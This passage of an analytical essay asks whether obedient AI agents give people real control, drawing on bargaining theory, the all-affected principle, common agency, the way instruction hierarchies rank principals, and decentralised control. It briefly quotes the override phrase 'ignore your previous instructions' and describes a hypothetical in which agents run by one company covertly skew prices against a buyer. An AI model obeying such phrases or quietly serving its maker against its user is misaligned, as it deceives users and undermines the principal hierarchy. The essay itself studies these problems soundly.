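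People whose agents negotiate less well may not notice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents spent a week trading real belongings on behalf of the company's San Francisco staff. They closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, and in two of them it randomly gave each person either a stronger or a weaker model. Sellers with the stronger model received $2.68 more per item and buyers with it paid $2.45 less, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, but people with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

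Liang and Xu found that, between two OpenAI models, the more capable one took the larger share of the profit. But when they matched the top models of different companies, Alibaba's kept only 27 per cent of the profit as a seller, though it was highly capable by other measures. Paying more for a more capable agent may therefore not buy a better negotiator. This is only slightly reassuring, because large firms can test many agents and choose the best, and most individuals can't.

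Krier responds to the general worry about inequality, though he doesn't name Kulveit. He expects good agents to become so cheap that the rich gain little by paying more, noting that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Governments could give poorer people vouchers for agents, much as Sweden gives parents school vouchers. Weak parties can also join together, as the ten thousand residents do.

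The comparison with phones holds only if extra computing power soon stops improving a negotiator. Shahidi and colleagues expect the returns to diminish eventually, but they note that until then people will spend more on agents when more is at stake. Vouchers guarantee a minimum, but how a deal is divided depends on the difference between the two sides. Pooling seems the best reply because it directly addresses Kulveit's point about coordination, but a pool of ten thousand people has to overcome the problem that Mailath and Postlewaite described.

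Krier and Kulveit are also partly measuring different things. Suppose a deal creates a gain of 100 and the weaker agent gets 20 of it for its principal. If the principal would otherwise have had no deal, she is 20 better off and Krier's argument holds. If she would have split the gain equally without AI, she is 30 worse off. Either way, the stronger side gains more, and over thousands of deals it can use those gains to buy even stronger agents. Such bargaining can make everyone richer while leaving most people with less influence over what happens.

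### Who holds the rights at the start

Bargaining starts from what each person is already entitled to. If the law lets the carpenter saw in the evening, the translator pays him 40 a week for quiet. If the law gives her a right to quiet, she pays nothing. The evenings are quiet either way, but she is about 2,000 a year better off under the second law.

When people are poor, the starting rights also determine what happens. Suppose a haulier saves 20 a week by sending lorries down the street where the child with asthma lives. The family can afford at most 5 a week to keep them away, but would not accept less than 60 to let them through, so the lorries will use the street unless the family starts with the right to block them.

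| Who holds the right | Offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The haulier may use the street | The family offers 5, and the haulier wants at least 20 | Lorries pass the house |
| The family may refuse lorries | The haulier offers 20, and the family wants at least 60 | Lorries go another way |

Both results are Pareto efficient, and the family's wishes, the agents' loyalty and the cost of bargaining are the same in both rows. Krier accepts that the starting position matters and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash. He adds that people tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which makes the starting position matter even more.

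Starting rights can also determine whether a stable deal exists. Suppose the two factories and the laundry reach their best total of 40 when both factories shut and the laundry works in clean air. If the law entitles the laundry to clean air, the laundry earns the 40 alone, and no pair can do better by leaving. Deals go round in a circle only if the factories are free to pollute. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result also depends on starting rights. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that two people who own something in equal shares can always settle efficiently who should buy the other out, even if neither knows what it is worth to the other.

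Some rights become more dangerous when agents make bargaining easy. If the law lets anyone make noise, a person can buy a siren just to be paid not to use it. Today he would have to negotiate with a thousand neighbours himself, which is not worth the trouble. With agents, he could collect a small payment from each in seconds.

Krier calls the choice of starting rights constitutional. He would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics. He thinks agents could improve those politics, for instance by representing citizens in continuous debate about policy. So the principals would need joint control over the rights before their agents' bargains could give them much joint control over anything else. They would also need someone to protect those rights. Krier cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that people who hold political power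 cannot credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody above them can enforce the promise. He hopes that open records of every deal would make bribery and expropriation politically damaging, which is plausible while voters can still remove the people responsible.

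## People whom no agent represents

Krier's scheme gives everyone an advocate, but the argument from obedient AI does not. Its premise is that every AI system has a principal, which is easily confused with the claim that every person has an AI system. The premise could be true even if most people had no AI system.

Suppose n principals instruct n agents, and the outcome g(a₁, …, aₙ, w) also affects m other people who have no agent and no other way to influence it. The proof that the principals can jointly bring about any outcome that g allows still holds, because it requires only that every action in the list belongs to somebody's obedient agent. So n people can have complete joint capacity over an outcome that affects n + m people. If one of the m changes her mind about what she wants, the outcome g(s(p), w) changes only if some principal cares about her wishes, because p contains only the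 principals' wants.

In the extreme case, one person owns every AI system. Every system then obeys a human, but everyone else depends on the owner's goodwill. Some people think the whole dispute is about this kind of concentration.

A person without an AI agent isn't always excluded, since in the proof anyone who acts for herself counts as her own agent. But her action may have very little effect, as with the flat-hunter's one careful letter.

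### A good deal for two parties

A quarry wants to pump groundwater from under a landowner's field. The water is worth 50 to the quarry, and pumping would cost the landowner 20 in lost grazing. Their agents agree on a price of 35, so each side gains 15. Pumping will also lower the water in the wells of twelve nearby families, costing each family 5. The families have no agents and do not hear about the deal.

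| | Quarry | Landowner | Twelve families | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The deal | 15 | 15 | −60 | −30 |
| The families pay 40 to stop the deal | 20 | 20 | −40 | 0 |

The deal is Pareto efficient for its two parties, because a different price would help one at the other's expense and cancelling it would hurt both. It is not efficient for all fourteen, because everyone does better in the last row. The twelve families had no agent to propose that payment. An agent acting for them could have done so, though it would have met the usual obstacles to bargaining in a group.

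Cheap bargaining made matters worse here. Suppose that before AI, lawyers, surveys and meetings would have cost the quarry and the landowner 40 between them. They gain only 30 from the deal, so they would not have made it, and the families would have kept their water. Agents that negotiate for almost nothing remove the costs that protected the families by accident. If only some people have agents, we cannot tell from the falling cost of agreements whether people as a whole are better off.

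### Who has AI to instruct

About one in five working-age people uses generative AI. The table shows Microsoft's estimates for people aged 15 to 64. The figures up to March 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and those for the second quarter come from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026).

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
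|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The gap in use between North and South has grown from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, which Microsoft describes as a widening divide. But the ratio has hardly changed, so use in the South is growing almost as fast proportionally. Differences between countries are larger. Use reached 73.3 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3 per cent in Singapore in the second quarter, while the United States ranked 21st in the first quarter, at 31.3 per cent.

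Much of the gap seems to come from basic infrastructure. Microsoft reports that 90.1 per cent of people in the North have internet access, against 65.7 per cent in the South. If we divide the first-quarter figures by these shares, about 31 per cent of internet users in the North and 23 per cent in the South use generative AI, and the ratio falls to 1.3. This correction is rough because the internet figures cover people of all ages.

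These estimates count anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, for any purpose. Microsoft derives them from usage data on its own platforms, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that they are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. They don't measure the use of agents. The share of people who have an AI system that acts for them must be smaller, since today's agents run on generative AI and most people use it only to get answers. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) lists the use of agents by income and region among the things researchers still need to measure. Some data exist for software, where Microsoft counted 83,000 proposed code changes associated with AI agents on GitHub in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026.

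Figures for organisations are less complete. In 2025, 17 per cent of small firms and 30 per cent of medium-sized ones used AI, according to OECD data in Inc. Arabia's *OECD report 61 percent of SMEs use AI*. The title's 61 per cent comes from a separate survey of 2,018 small and medium-sized firms in twelve countries. The OECD reached these firms through online platforms, so they were probably keener on technology than most.

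Firms can have AI in places where many people lack it. The World Bank found that formal businesses in Nigeria use AI about as much as American ones, according to Nairametrics' *Microsoft warns Africa risks becoming AI consumer, cites weak adoption* (2026). Most Nigerians work outside the formal sector. The same article mentions a Google and Ipsos survey that puts Nigerian use above a global average of 62 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's figure of 18.8 per cent unless the survey mostly reached people who were already online.

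The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) argues that poorer countries don't need large models, because small, cheap tools adapted to local conditions can already help doctors and farmers. That may well be right about health and harvests, but a tool that recognises a crop disease does not help a farmer negotiate a price with a buyer's capable agent.

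### Weak agents, children and future people

Sharp and colleagues distinguish three ways people can be unequal: whether they have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. A firm with a thousand agents can try a thousand approaches at once, although it gains less when the agents are all alike. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents may work less well in some languages than in others. Some people will also decline to use agents on principle, and Sharp and colleagues worry that they will lose out if public offices come to expect everyone to use them.

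*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses credentials that let an agent deal only with agents of similar ability, as a remedy for differences in quality between agents. This might suit two people arranging the sale of a bicycle, but it is less help to a tenant who needs to rent a flat from a landlord with a much better agent.

Young children cannot instruct an AI agent. When a mother tells her agent to find a school for her daughter, the agent's principal is the mother. If she has misjudged what her daughter needs, a more obedient agent will carry out the mistake more reliably. The daughter will be able to object in a few years, perhaps in time to change schools.

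Future people cannot object in time. Suppose the quarry empties the aquifer over sixty years. The people who then have no water may own excellent agents, but this year's pumping will be part of the circumstances w they inherit, and none of their instructions can change it.

The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö denies that this leaves anyone out. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, he claims that we cannot affect people who will live several generations from now, apart from those covered by our ordinary concern for close descendants. Derek Parfit famously argued that a large decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who eventually live with its consequences would not have been born otherwise. It is then hard to say that the decision made them worse off. Even if this is right, it concerns harm rather than control. The people beside the empty aquifer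 will want water, but what they want will not affect whether they have any.

### Companies and states as principals

Sometimes the agent that matters most to a person works for somebody else. When a company's agent rejects a job application, it is obeying its principal, the company. It considers the applicant's wishes only as far as the company, its customers or the law make it do so.

This is where Kulveit's doubts about personal AI representatives begin. He asks us to imagine, purely for illustration, that people now have 60 per cent of the world's agency, or roughly its ability to pursue goals, while companies have 20 per cent and states 20 per cent. Someone who expects loyal AI to increase the people's share has to explain why companies and states would do without it. If they get it too, what matters is who gains more. If AI multiplies people's agency by a and that of organisations by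 b, the people's share becomes

> 60a / (60a + 40b)

The share stays at 60 per cent if a equals b and falls below half once b is more than 1.5 times a. With a = 2 and b = 5, it is 37.5 per cent, even though each person can do twice as much as before.

Kulveit expects b to be larger, partly because companies have more money and can coordinate their agents better. He also points out that companies now rely on human brains, which work well for individuals but rather badly as parts of a firm. Knowledge gets lost between colleagues and decisions wait for meetings. Companies that use AI for this thinking remove a handicap that individuals never had.

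A director now needs employees, who can resign, talk to a journalist or work slowly. If obedient agents replace the staff, the director no longer has to persuade subordinates. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions have kept serving human interests partly because they depend on people. Institutions that replace their staff with agents lose that dependence.

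His division treats people and organisations as rivals, which is too simple. A housing cooperative may do just what its members want, and people's pension funds own part of many companies. Suppose half of the organisations' agency answers to ordinary people. The people's share then starts at 80 per cent and falls to about 69 per cent with a = 2 and b = 5. This correction makes the decline smaller, but removes it only if all organisations answer to people.

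The claim about coordination also needs qualifying. Companies compete with each other, which gives customers some power over them. Departments with conflicting targets will probably give their agents conflicting instructions. And if small firms use AI as little as the OECD's figures suggest, they are in much the same position as individuals. The advantage Kulveit describes belongs mainly to large organisations, and its size is uncertain. He admits that nobody has a good theory of how differences in intelligence affect the bargains people can expect.

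### The all-affected principle

Most of us would agree that the families near the quarry should have had a say. A maxim in the emperor Justinian's law code held that what touches everyone alike needs everyone's approval. Its modern version, the *all-affected principle*, holds that if a decision affects you, you should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024) illustrate it in *The All-Affected Principle* with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, but only Texas and the United States have any legal authority over him. Under the all-affected principle, everyone in the world should have a say.

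The principle is hard to limit. Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general rule for deciding whom a democracy should include. But he recalled a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

Robert Goodin accepted this consequence in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). As Fung and Gray report his view, everyone should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might possibly affect them. The word "possibly" avoids circularity, because who is actually affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who may vote. But almost any decision might affect almost anybody. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading of the all-affected principle is the only coherent one, and that the principle then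 cannot do its original job of marking where one group of decision makers ends and another begins.

One reply is to give people more votes when they have more at stake. Suppose the quarry's water would also make gravel cheaper for 10,000 customers, who would each gain 0.001. If each affected household or firm has one vote and follows its own interests, the deal passes by 10,002 votes to 12. If votes are proportional to stakes, the customers have 10 in total, the quarry and the landowner together have 30 and the families have 60, so the deal fails. But somebody would have to measure the stakes, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

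Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* compares proportional voting with a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that discourages people from exaggerating their stakes. Everyone gets the same total voting power and can spread it over different decisions as they like, so a vote spent on a quarry is not available for a school. An AI agent could spread its principal's votes sensibly over thousands of decisions. Someone without an agent would have to follow them all herself, so the people who most need this kind of vote would find it hardest to use.

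*Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* offers another reply, limiting the principle to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. This would cover an interest in drinking water but not one in cheap gravel.

Fung and Gray also describe a more modest use, as a tripwire. If a decision damages someone's important interests and she cannot influence it, that is a reason to investigate, though the right remedy may not be a vote. This is enough for the quarry case, because we can see that twelve families are left out without settling the boundaries of democracy.

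### Who could stand in for the absent

The state is the obvious stand-in for these people, since it could forbid or tax the pumping. Kulveit also looks to the state, but he, Douglas and others explain in a paper why relying on it is risky. Governments have had to listen to people partly because they depend on their taxes. If a government instead collects its money from AI companies and distributes it to citizens, the citizens need the government much more than it needs them. The state also mainly represents its own citizens, so it may do little for a village across the border.

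The state could also give everyone an agent. Sharp and colleagues discuss *universal basic agency*, the idea that justice requires everyone to have an agent good enough to be really useful, even if some people have better ones. They note that a single government provider could lock people in and weaken competition, and that the state could subsidize private agents instead. Either approach would help only people who can give an agent instructions.

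Liability rules can protect people who have no agent when the deal is made. If the quarry and the landowner had to compensate the families in full, they would owe 60 on a deal that gains them 30, so their own agents would advise against it. But this works only if the families are likely enough to win compensation. If their chance is below one half, the expected payment is less than 30 and the deal goes ahead. If a lawsuit costs 8, no family will sue alone to recover 5. Sharp and colleagues note that existing law deals badly with disadvantages that build up from many small asymmetries instead of one clear wrong. If ten quarries each lowered the wells a little, a family might struggle to prove what any one of them had done. The quarry company may also no longer exist in sixty years.

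A weaker safeguard is a duty to examine effects on absent people before deciding. Agents could make this easy, since the quarry's agent could estimate the effect on every well in the district within minutes. But that agent works for the quarry, and if the quarry tells it to take the narrowest view the law permits, an obedient agent will do so.

Some countries have appointed guardians for future people. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but cannot veto decisions. Israel's parliament created a similar post in 2001 but did not refill it after the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Living people can abolish such a post if it becomes inconvenient, and future people cannot defend it.

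New Zealand has tried to make this kind of representative less dependent on one party. Since 2017 the Whanganui River has been a legal person with two human representatives, one nominated by the Crown and one by the river's Māori tribes. Each side can notice if the other's nominee neglects the river.

An AI system could read every planning application in the country on behalf of future people, but somebody alive has to write its instructions. If it obeys them, it represents that person's opinion of what future people will need. It may serve future people better by departing from its instructions whenever it thinks those people would want something else, but then nobody controls it.

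## One AI model that serves many principals

Most AI systems already in use take instructions from several parties at once. When a passenger asks an airline's chatbot for a refund, the answer depends on the passenger, the airline, and the company that trained the underlying model. Copies of that model may be answering millions of other people at the same time. The argument that obedient AI leads to human control was based on the assumption that each agent has one principal, so we need to know what obedience means when an agent has several.

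### Several principals, one agent

Economists call this situation common agency. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) gives a general theory of it. Several principals each offer an agent a reward that depends on the result, without consulting one another. The agent adds up the offers and picks an action, or turns the work down. The principals can see the result but not what the agent did.

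Common agency is *delegated* when the principals choose to give a decision to the same agent, as when manufacturers share a sales agent. It is *intrinsic* when the agent already has the right to decide and the people affected try to influence the decision, as when a firm decides how much to pollute and state and federal governments both tax its pollution. AI produces both kinds. A bank and its customer may both choose to rely on the bank's chatbot. If a ministry uses a model to assess benefit claims, the claimants did not choose the model and can influence it only through how they word their claims.

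Bernheim and Whinston prove that, whatever the agent does in equilibrium, the principals together pay the least that would have induced her to do it. This is because each principal can design his offer so that it cancels the others' offers and puts a new package in their place. If a cheaper package led to the same action, any one of them would gain by switching to it.

The other result is about whether she does what is best for the principals as a group. The *first-best* action is the one they would choose if they could watch her work, and the first-best cost is what they would then pay for it. Bernheim and Whinston show that, quite generally, principals who act separately get the efficient action exactly when colluding principals could get the first-best action at first-best cost. This is so if, for example, the agent doesn't mind risk or doesn't care which action she takes. Otherwise the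 principals already lose something because her work is hidden, and lose more by failing to cooperate.

### Two manufacturers and a sales agent

A towel maker and a soap maker share a sales agent. She handles routine orders worth 20 to each of them, and she is also trying to win a hotel chain as a customer, which would be worth 40 to each. If she works hard, she succeeds three times in four, and otherwise one time in four. She would do the easy version of the job for a flat 25. Because the makers can't see how hard she works, the cheapest way to make hard work worth her while is to pay her 64 if she wins the customer and 16 if she doesn't, which averages 52. (Her satisfaction is the square root of her pay, minus 2 if she works hard, and she needs 5 to take the job.)

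Hard work is worth 20 to each maker and costs 27 more. Together they would gladly pay this, but neither would pay it alone.

| | This maker gets | The other maker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pays for hard work | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| This maker alone pays the extra 27 | 10.5 | 37.5 |
| They share all costs equally | 24 | 24 |

The first row is a Nash equilibrium in which each maker is *free-riding*, or waiting for the other to pay for something that benefits both. With these numbers the last row is also an equilibrium, so the makers might still reach it. But if the customer were worth between 27 and 30 to each maker, no equilibrium would include hard work, even though it would still be worthwhile for the two together. The problem tends to grow with the number of principals, because each one weighs a smaller share of the gain against the whole extra cost.

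Principals who want opposite things may pay too much instead. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) compares Western work on incentives with *active systems theory*, a tradition that developed in parallel. In that theory's model, principals share the agent's costs if their interests are not too different. If their interests are nearly opposed, one principal outbids the rest and overpays. Suppose an agent can do A or B with equal ease, A is worth 10 to one principal, and B is worth 7 to the other. The first principal has to offer 7 to get A, and the agent receives 7 for something she would have done for nothing. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, principals avoid this because they can also charge the agent for a result they dislike. The principal who wants that result then has to cover the charge, so his money passes through the agent to his rival.

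### Instructions instead of payments

Much of this theory depends on money, which does not motivate AI agents the way it motivates people. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that an AI program built to care about its own resources would have the same conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

A model's behavior depends on its training, the system prompt (standing instructions that a business writes for every conversation) and what the user types. Bernheim and Whinston's principals had to spend money to cancel each other's offers, and a principal who has to pay will stop when the price exceeds what the result is worth to him. But influencing a model in these ways doesn't get more expensive as the writer becomes more insistent. Anyone can write that their instruction matters most, and a user can type "ignore your previous instructions".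 Somebody therefore has to ration influence or rank the principals.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, ration it. Their principals are not people but aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A scoring program for each aim rates the words that the model might produce next, and the user sets a weight for each aim. Each aim can then add a bonus to any word, up to its weight times its score, and the bonuses it pays count against it. The model moves towards words with large total bonuses:

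> new probability of a word ∝ old probability × exp(total bonus / τ)

The number τ measures how firmly the model sticks to its original habits. Chen and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium result, which they describe as the best one for the user after subtracting a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty grows with the number of aims. It looks a lot like free-riding, though they see it as a safeguard. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give either of two answers, τ is 1, and one answer scores 3 higher on each of two aims. The rules of their game imply that the better answer comes up about 63 per cent of the time in equilibrium, compared with 79 per cent if a single principal held both aims. With the τ of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues used in their experiments, the figures are 96 and 98 per cent, so the loss is small in practice.

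They tested the method on 1,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, using a small model, Alpaca-7B. They scored each method on the range and quality of the trade-offs it could offer between helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method scored 261, and the best of three rivals scored 114. In another test, which added humour as a third aim, it beat its one rival by only 7.26 to 7.17. In the first test, the same two scoring programs assigned the rewards and graded the answers, which may have inflated the method's score. Because a single user sets the weights, the experiments don't show what would happen if the principals were people who disagreed about them.

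### How companies rank the principals

The companies that train the leading models mostly rely on ranking instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has sorted instructions into five levels since September 2025. No one can override root rules, the highest level. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can adjust them for a particular product. Next come instructions from "developers", meaning businesses that build on the model, and then those from users. The lowest level is guidelines, which are defaults that businesses and users can change. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher level.

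The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is less strict. Claude should normally trust Anthropic most, then the businesses that deploy it, then users, but Anthropic says this is not a rigid hierarchy. A business may restrict Claude to questions about cooking or give it another name, but it may not turn Claude against the user. For instance, Claude should always tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Claude may also refuse a request from Anthropic that is seriously unethical. Both companies revise these documents fairly often.

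Suppose a travel company tells its assistant to offer only partner hotels, and a user asks for the cheapest room in town, which is at a hotel that isn't a partner. Under either set of rules, the assistant offers her a partner's room. It obeys the company, so her request doesn't fully determine what it does. She controls only the choices that the company and the model's maker leave to her. If the assistant tells her that it covers only partner hotels, she loses little, because she can search elsewhere. If the company could make it claim that the partner's room was the cheapest, she would lose much more and would not know it.

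So "every AI system obeys its principal" can be true even when a system never does what its user wants. Defenders of the inference could reply that the travel company is also a principal and that people run it, but the passenger and the hotel guest were supposed to gain an obedient agent.

### One company's model on both sides of a deal

Kolt describes a conflict of interest in which a customer's AI agent negotiates the price of a product with the seller's AI agent, and the same company developed and operates both. American agency law forbids a human agent to help the other side in a deal or to use her principal's confidential information for someone else. She may sometimes act for both sides if both consent, but Kolt thinks it impractical or impossible to get informed consent from the thousands or millions of people who use a popular system. He uses these rules as a guide, since most lawyers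 agree that software is not an agent in the legal sense.

Suppose a seller would accept as little as 500 for a piano, a buyer would pay as much as 900, and the company that runs both their agents takes 5 per cent of the price. Both tell their agents to get a good deal. A sale at 550 earns the company 27.50, and a sale at 850 earns it 42.50. If the company's training made its agents favour slightly higher prices, the buyer could pay 300 more so that the company could earn 15 more. She would see only her own agent's conversation, which would look like ordinary hard bargaining. Her agent would not have broken any instruction, because "a good deal" is vague enough to let the company's interests influence the price.

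A ban on having the same model negotiate for both sides, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with its staff's belongings, would be too strict. Two copies that cannot read each other's conversations are rather like two lawyers who went to the same law school. The conflict of interest comes from a shared memory, or from a company that gains more from one result than from another. Anthropic's constitution makes roughly this distinction for Claude, which should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation but not represent their interests.

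A shared agent can also harm people it doesn't serve. Advertisers commonly have a platform bid for space on web pages, and one platform may bid for several advertisers who want the same space. Say the space is worth 10 to one advertiser and 8 to another, and the website will accept 2. If separate agents bid in an ordinary auction, the price rises to 8. A platform that serves both advertisers could bid for only one of them and pay the website 2. Bernheim and Whinston showed in 1985 that rival firms can keep prices high by hiring the same marketing agent.

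### A common agent as mediator

The platform profits by accounting for how its clients' bids affect each other. The same ability could do good when the clients are harming each other.

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied agents of this kind, which they called mediators, in a 2009 paper. A mediator offers to act for the players according to a rule announced in advance. Nobody has to accept, and it cannot force anyone who stays out. The two bakers whose Sunday work costs them 4 could use a mediator with this rule:

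> If both bakers hand me their opening hours, I close both shops on Sunday. If only one does, I open her shop.

If the other baker has handed over control of her hours, a baker who does the same gets 0, while one who keeps control gets −2 by opening or −3 by closing. If the other baker has kept control, a baker who hands it over gets the same result as she would from her own best choice. So handing over control is never worse than keeping it, and is sometimes better.

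A mediator that knew everyone's limits could also arrange the deals that separate agents miss because they hide those limits. But Myerson and Satterthwaite's result applies to mediators too, because people still have reason to misstate their limits if the mediator sets a price from what they tell it. The mediator does better only if it learns their limits another way, such as from years of their emails, which people may sensibly refuse to share.

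*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies shared agents that are companies, each advising many people. Each company wants the best total result for its own clients, and the clients follow its advice. Clients are paired at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player loses 2 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 5 and the other loses nothing. If each player had a separate loyal agent, nobody would cooperate and everyone would lose 4.

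Suppose one company advises 90 per cent of the players and another advises the rest. The large company's clients mostly meet each other, so it tells them all to cooperate, while the small company tells its clients not to cooperate.

| | Average result |
|---|---|
| Every player has a separate loyal agent | −4 |
| Client of the large company | −2.3 |
| Client of the small company | −0.4 |

Everyone is better off than with separate agents, but the small company's clients gain the most, at the others' expense. In a game where the majority wins, however, the larger company's clients did better, and in another game a medium-sized company's clients did best.

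Shaki and colleagues prove that shared advice changes what can happen in a single round only if at least one company advises people in more than one role, such as both buyers and sellers. Any benefit in a single round therefore depends on an arrangement that agency law disfavors.

In the example of the booking service with a hundred users, the outcome depends on how many clients each company has. If a company has 25 clients and lets one check the service constantly, that client gains 1 and the other 24 lose 0.05 each, or 1.2 in total, so the company does better to hold all its clients back. With 20 clients, the others would lose only 0.95, so the company lets them all check constantly. The service therefore runs well if four companies serve 25 users each, but if five serve 20 each, it is as slow as when every user had a separate agent.

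Shaki and colleagues' analysis is purely theoretical and assumes that companies care only about their clients' total result. The researchers suggest that AI models that learn from users' approval might come to behave roughly this way, but they do not claim that any current model does.

### Who controls the mediator

In the prisoner's dilemma, the large company gets its good result by giving each client advice that is bad for her individually. A client who told her agent not to cooperate would lose 0.4 on average instead of 2.3. If the agents obeyed such instructions, everyone would give them, and the average would return to −4. The company can look after its clients as a group only if they don't have individual control. Clients who could not override the advice would have the same reason to move to the small company. Shaki and colleagues assume that nobody switches and leave switching for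 later work.

The mediator in the bakery solves this problem by treating outsiders differently, which the large company cannot do because it doesn't know who advises the other player. If it did know, and told its clients to cooperate only with each other, they would lose 2.2 on average and the small company's clients would lose 4. Nobody would want to leave, and every outsider would want to join. This would be good for cooperation, but it would leave everyone dependent on a single company.

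Monderer and Tennenholtz's mediator has no interests of its own and keeps to its announced rule. But a company can change its model with an update, and Kolt points out that a company that has spent a great deal on its agents may expect them to serve its commercial interests to some degree. Bernheim and Whinston also considered a go-between, who takes the principals' offers and makes a single offer to the agent. This restores efficiency only if the principals cannot deal with the agent directly. Bernheim and Whinston's theory leaves the division of the gains almost entirely open, since it guarantees each principal only what she would have had if the agent had not taken part.

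Competition between a few such companies does not guarantee a good result either. Shaki and colleagues prove that if the companies deal with each other repeatedly and care enough about the future, they can approximately sustain any outcome that gives each company more than the worst the others could force on it. These outcomes include cooperation between rival companies, but also much poorer results. The clients only follow the companies' advice. When a client departs from the pattern, the companies cannot see which of them advised that client, so in the proof they take turns making secret test moves. If another company cheats during a test, the change in behaviour is larger than the testing company could have caused alone, which clears the testing company of suspicion.

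A user who dislikes her company's rules can complain or leave, but alone she can do little to change them. The fourteen households can at least discuss their house rule at the annual meeting. Kolt mentions an experiment by Saffron Huang and colleagues, published in 2024, in which members of the public helped write the principles for training a model. But the company chose to consult them, and it still decided what to do with the result.

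## Many controllers with local information

When one principal divides a job among many agents, or several people who agree completely each do part of it, nobody in the group has a reason to undercut or mislead anyone else. Control can still fail, because each member sees only some of what matters and can change only some of it.

### Acting without seeing

Let x be a quantity that ought to stay at 0, and suppose it runs away from 0 faster the further it has gone, roughly as a broom balanced on end does. Someone can push against it with a force u:

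> dx/dt = x + u

The left side is the rate at which x changes. Station 1 controls the push but has no instruments. Station 2 can measure x exactly but cannot push. The operators of both stations want x to stay at 0 and will do whatever helps.

One operator who could both read the instrument and apply the push could easily stabilise the system. She could push against any deviation with twice its size, so that u = −2x and dx/dt = −x. The deviation would then shrink by 63 per cent in each unit of time.

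The separate operators cannot keep x near 0, however clever they are. Station 1 must choose its whole schedule of pushes without knowing x, so the pushes are the same from any starting point. For two starting points 0.01 apart, the pushes cancel when we subtract one equation from the other. The gap between the two paths therefore grows at a rate equal to its own size, and after ten units of time it is about 220. No schedule can keep x near 0 on both paths. Station 2 knows which path is real, but its actions do not appear in the equation.

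For any given starting point, some schedule of pushes brings x to 0. So the operators have joint capacity in the sense of the earlier proof, which fixes the circumstances w and then finds suitable instructions. But they lack a schedule that works when they don't know w. Not knowing w did no harm in the laundry room, but here it prevents them from reliably bringing x to 0. A wire from station 2 to station 1 would solve the problem.

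### Fixed modes

Larger systems have many quantities that affect one another and many stations, each with a few instruments and levers. If the system is linear, meaning that effects are proportional to their causes and simply add up, we can write it as

> dx/dt = Ax + Bu, with readings y = Cx and pushes u = Ky

Here x, u and y are lists of numbers, and K is a table of how strongly each station reacts to each reading, with a zero wherever a station does not receive a reading. The whole system's behaviour is a mixture of patterns, or *modes*, that each grow or shrink at their own rate. These rates are the eigenvalues of the matrix A + BKC, and a mode dies away if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative.

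A *decentralised fixed mode* is a mode that stays the same whatever values we choose for the permitted entries of K. In the example, the growth rate of 1 is fixed because station 1 has no reading of its own and can't use station 2's, and station 2's reactions have no effect.

Shih-Ho Wang and Edward Davison introduced the idea in 1973. They claimed that giving the stations memory, so that they can react to past readings as well as present ones, does not shift a fixed mode. They also claimed that the stations can move every other mode as close as they like to any chosen value. (Complex values have to come in matching pairs.) Together these results give a condition for stability:

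Linear controllers whose rules do not change over time and that use only the readings each is allowed can stabilise the system if and only if every fixed mode dies away by itself.

Wang and Davison considered stations that each see only their own reading, and they left out a difficult part of the proof. *Constructive Stabilization and Pole Placement by Arbitrary Decentralized Architectures* (Alavian and Rotkowitz, 2017) supplies that part and extends the result to any pattern of who sees what. If every station sees everything, the only fixed modes are those that no control input affects or no measurement detects. Restricting what each station sees can add fixed modes but never remove any. Fixed modes are easy to find, because randomly chosen feedback gains that respect these restrictions almost certainly move every mode that can move.

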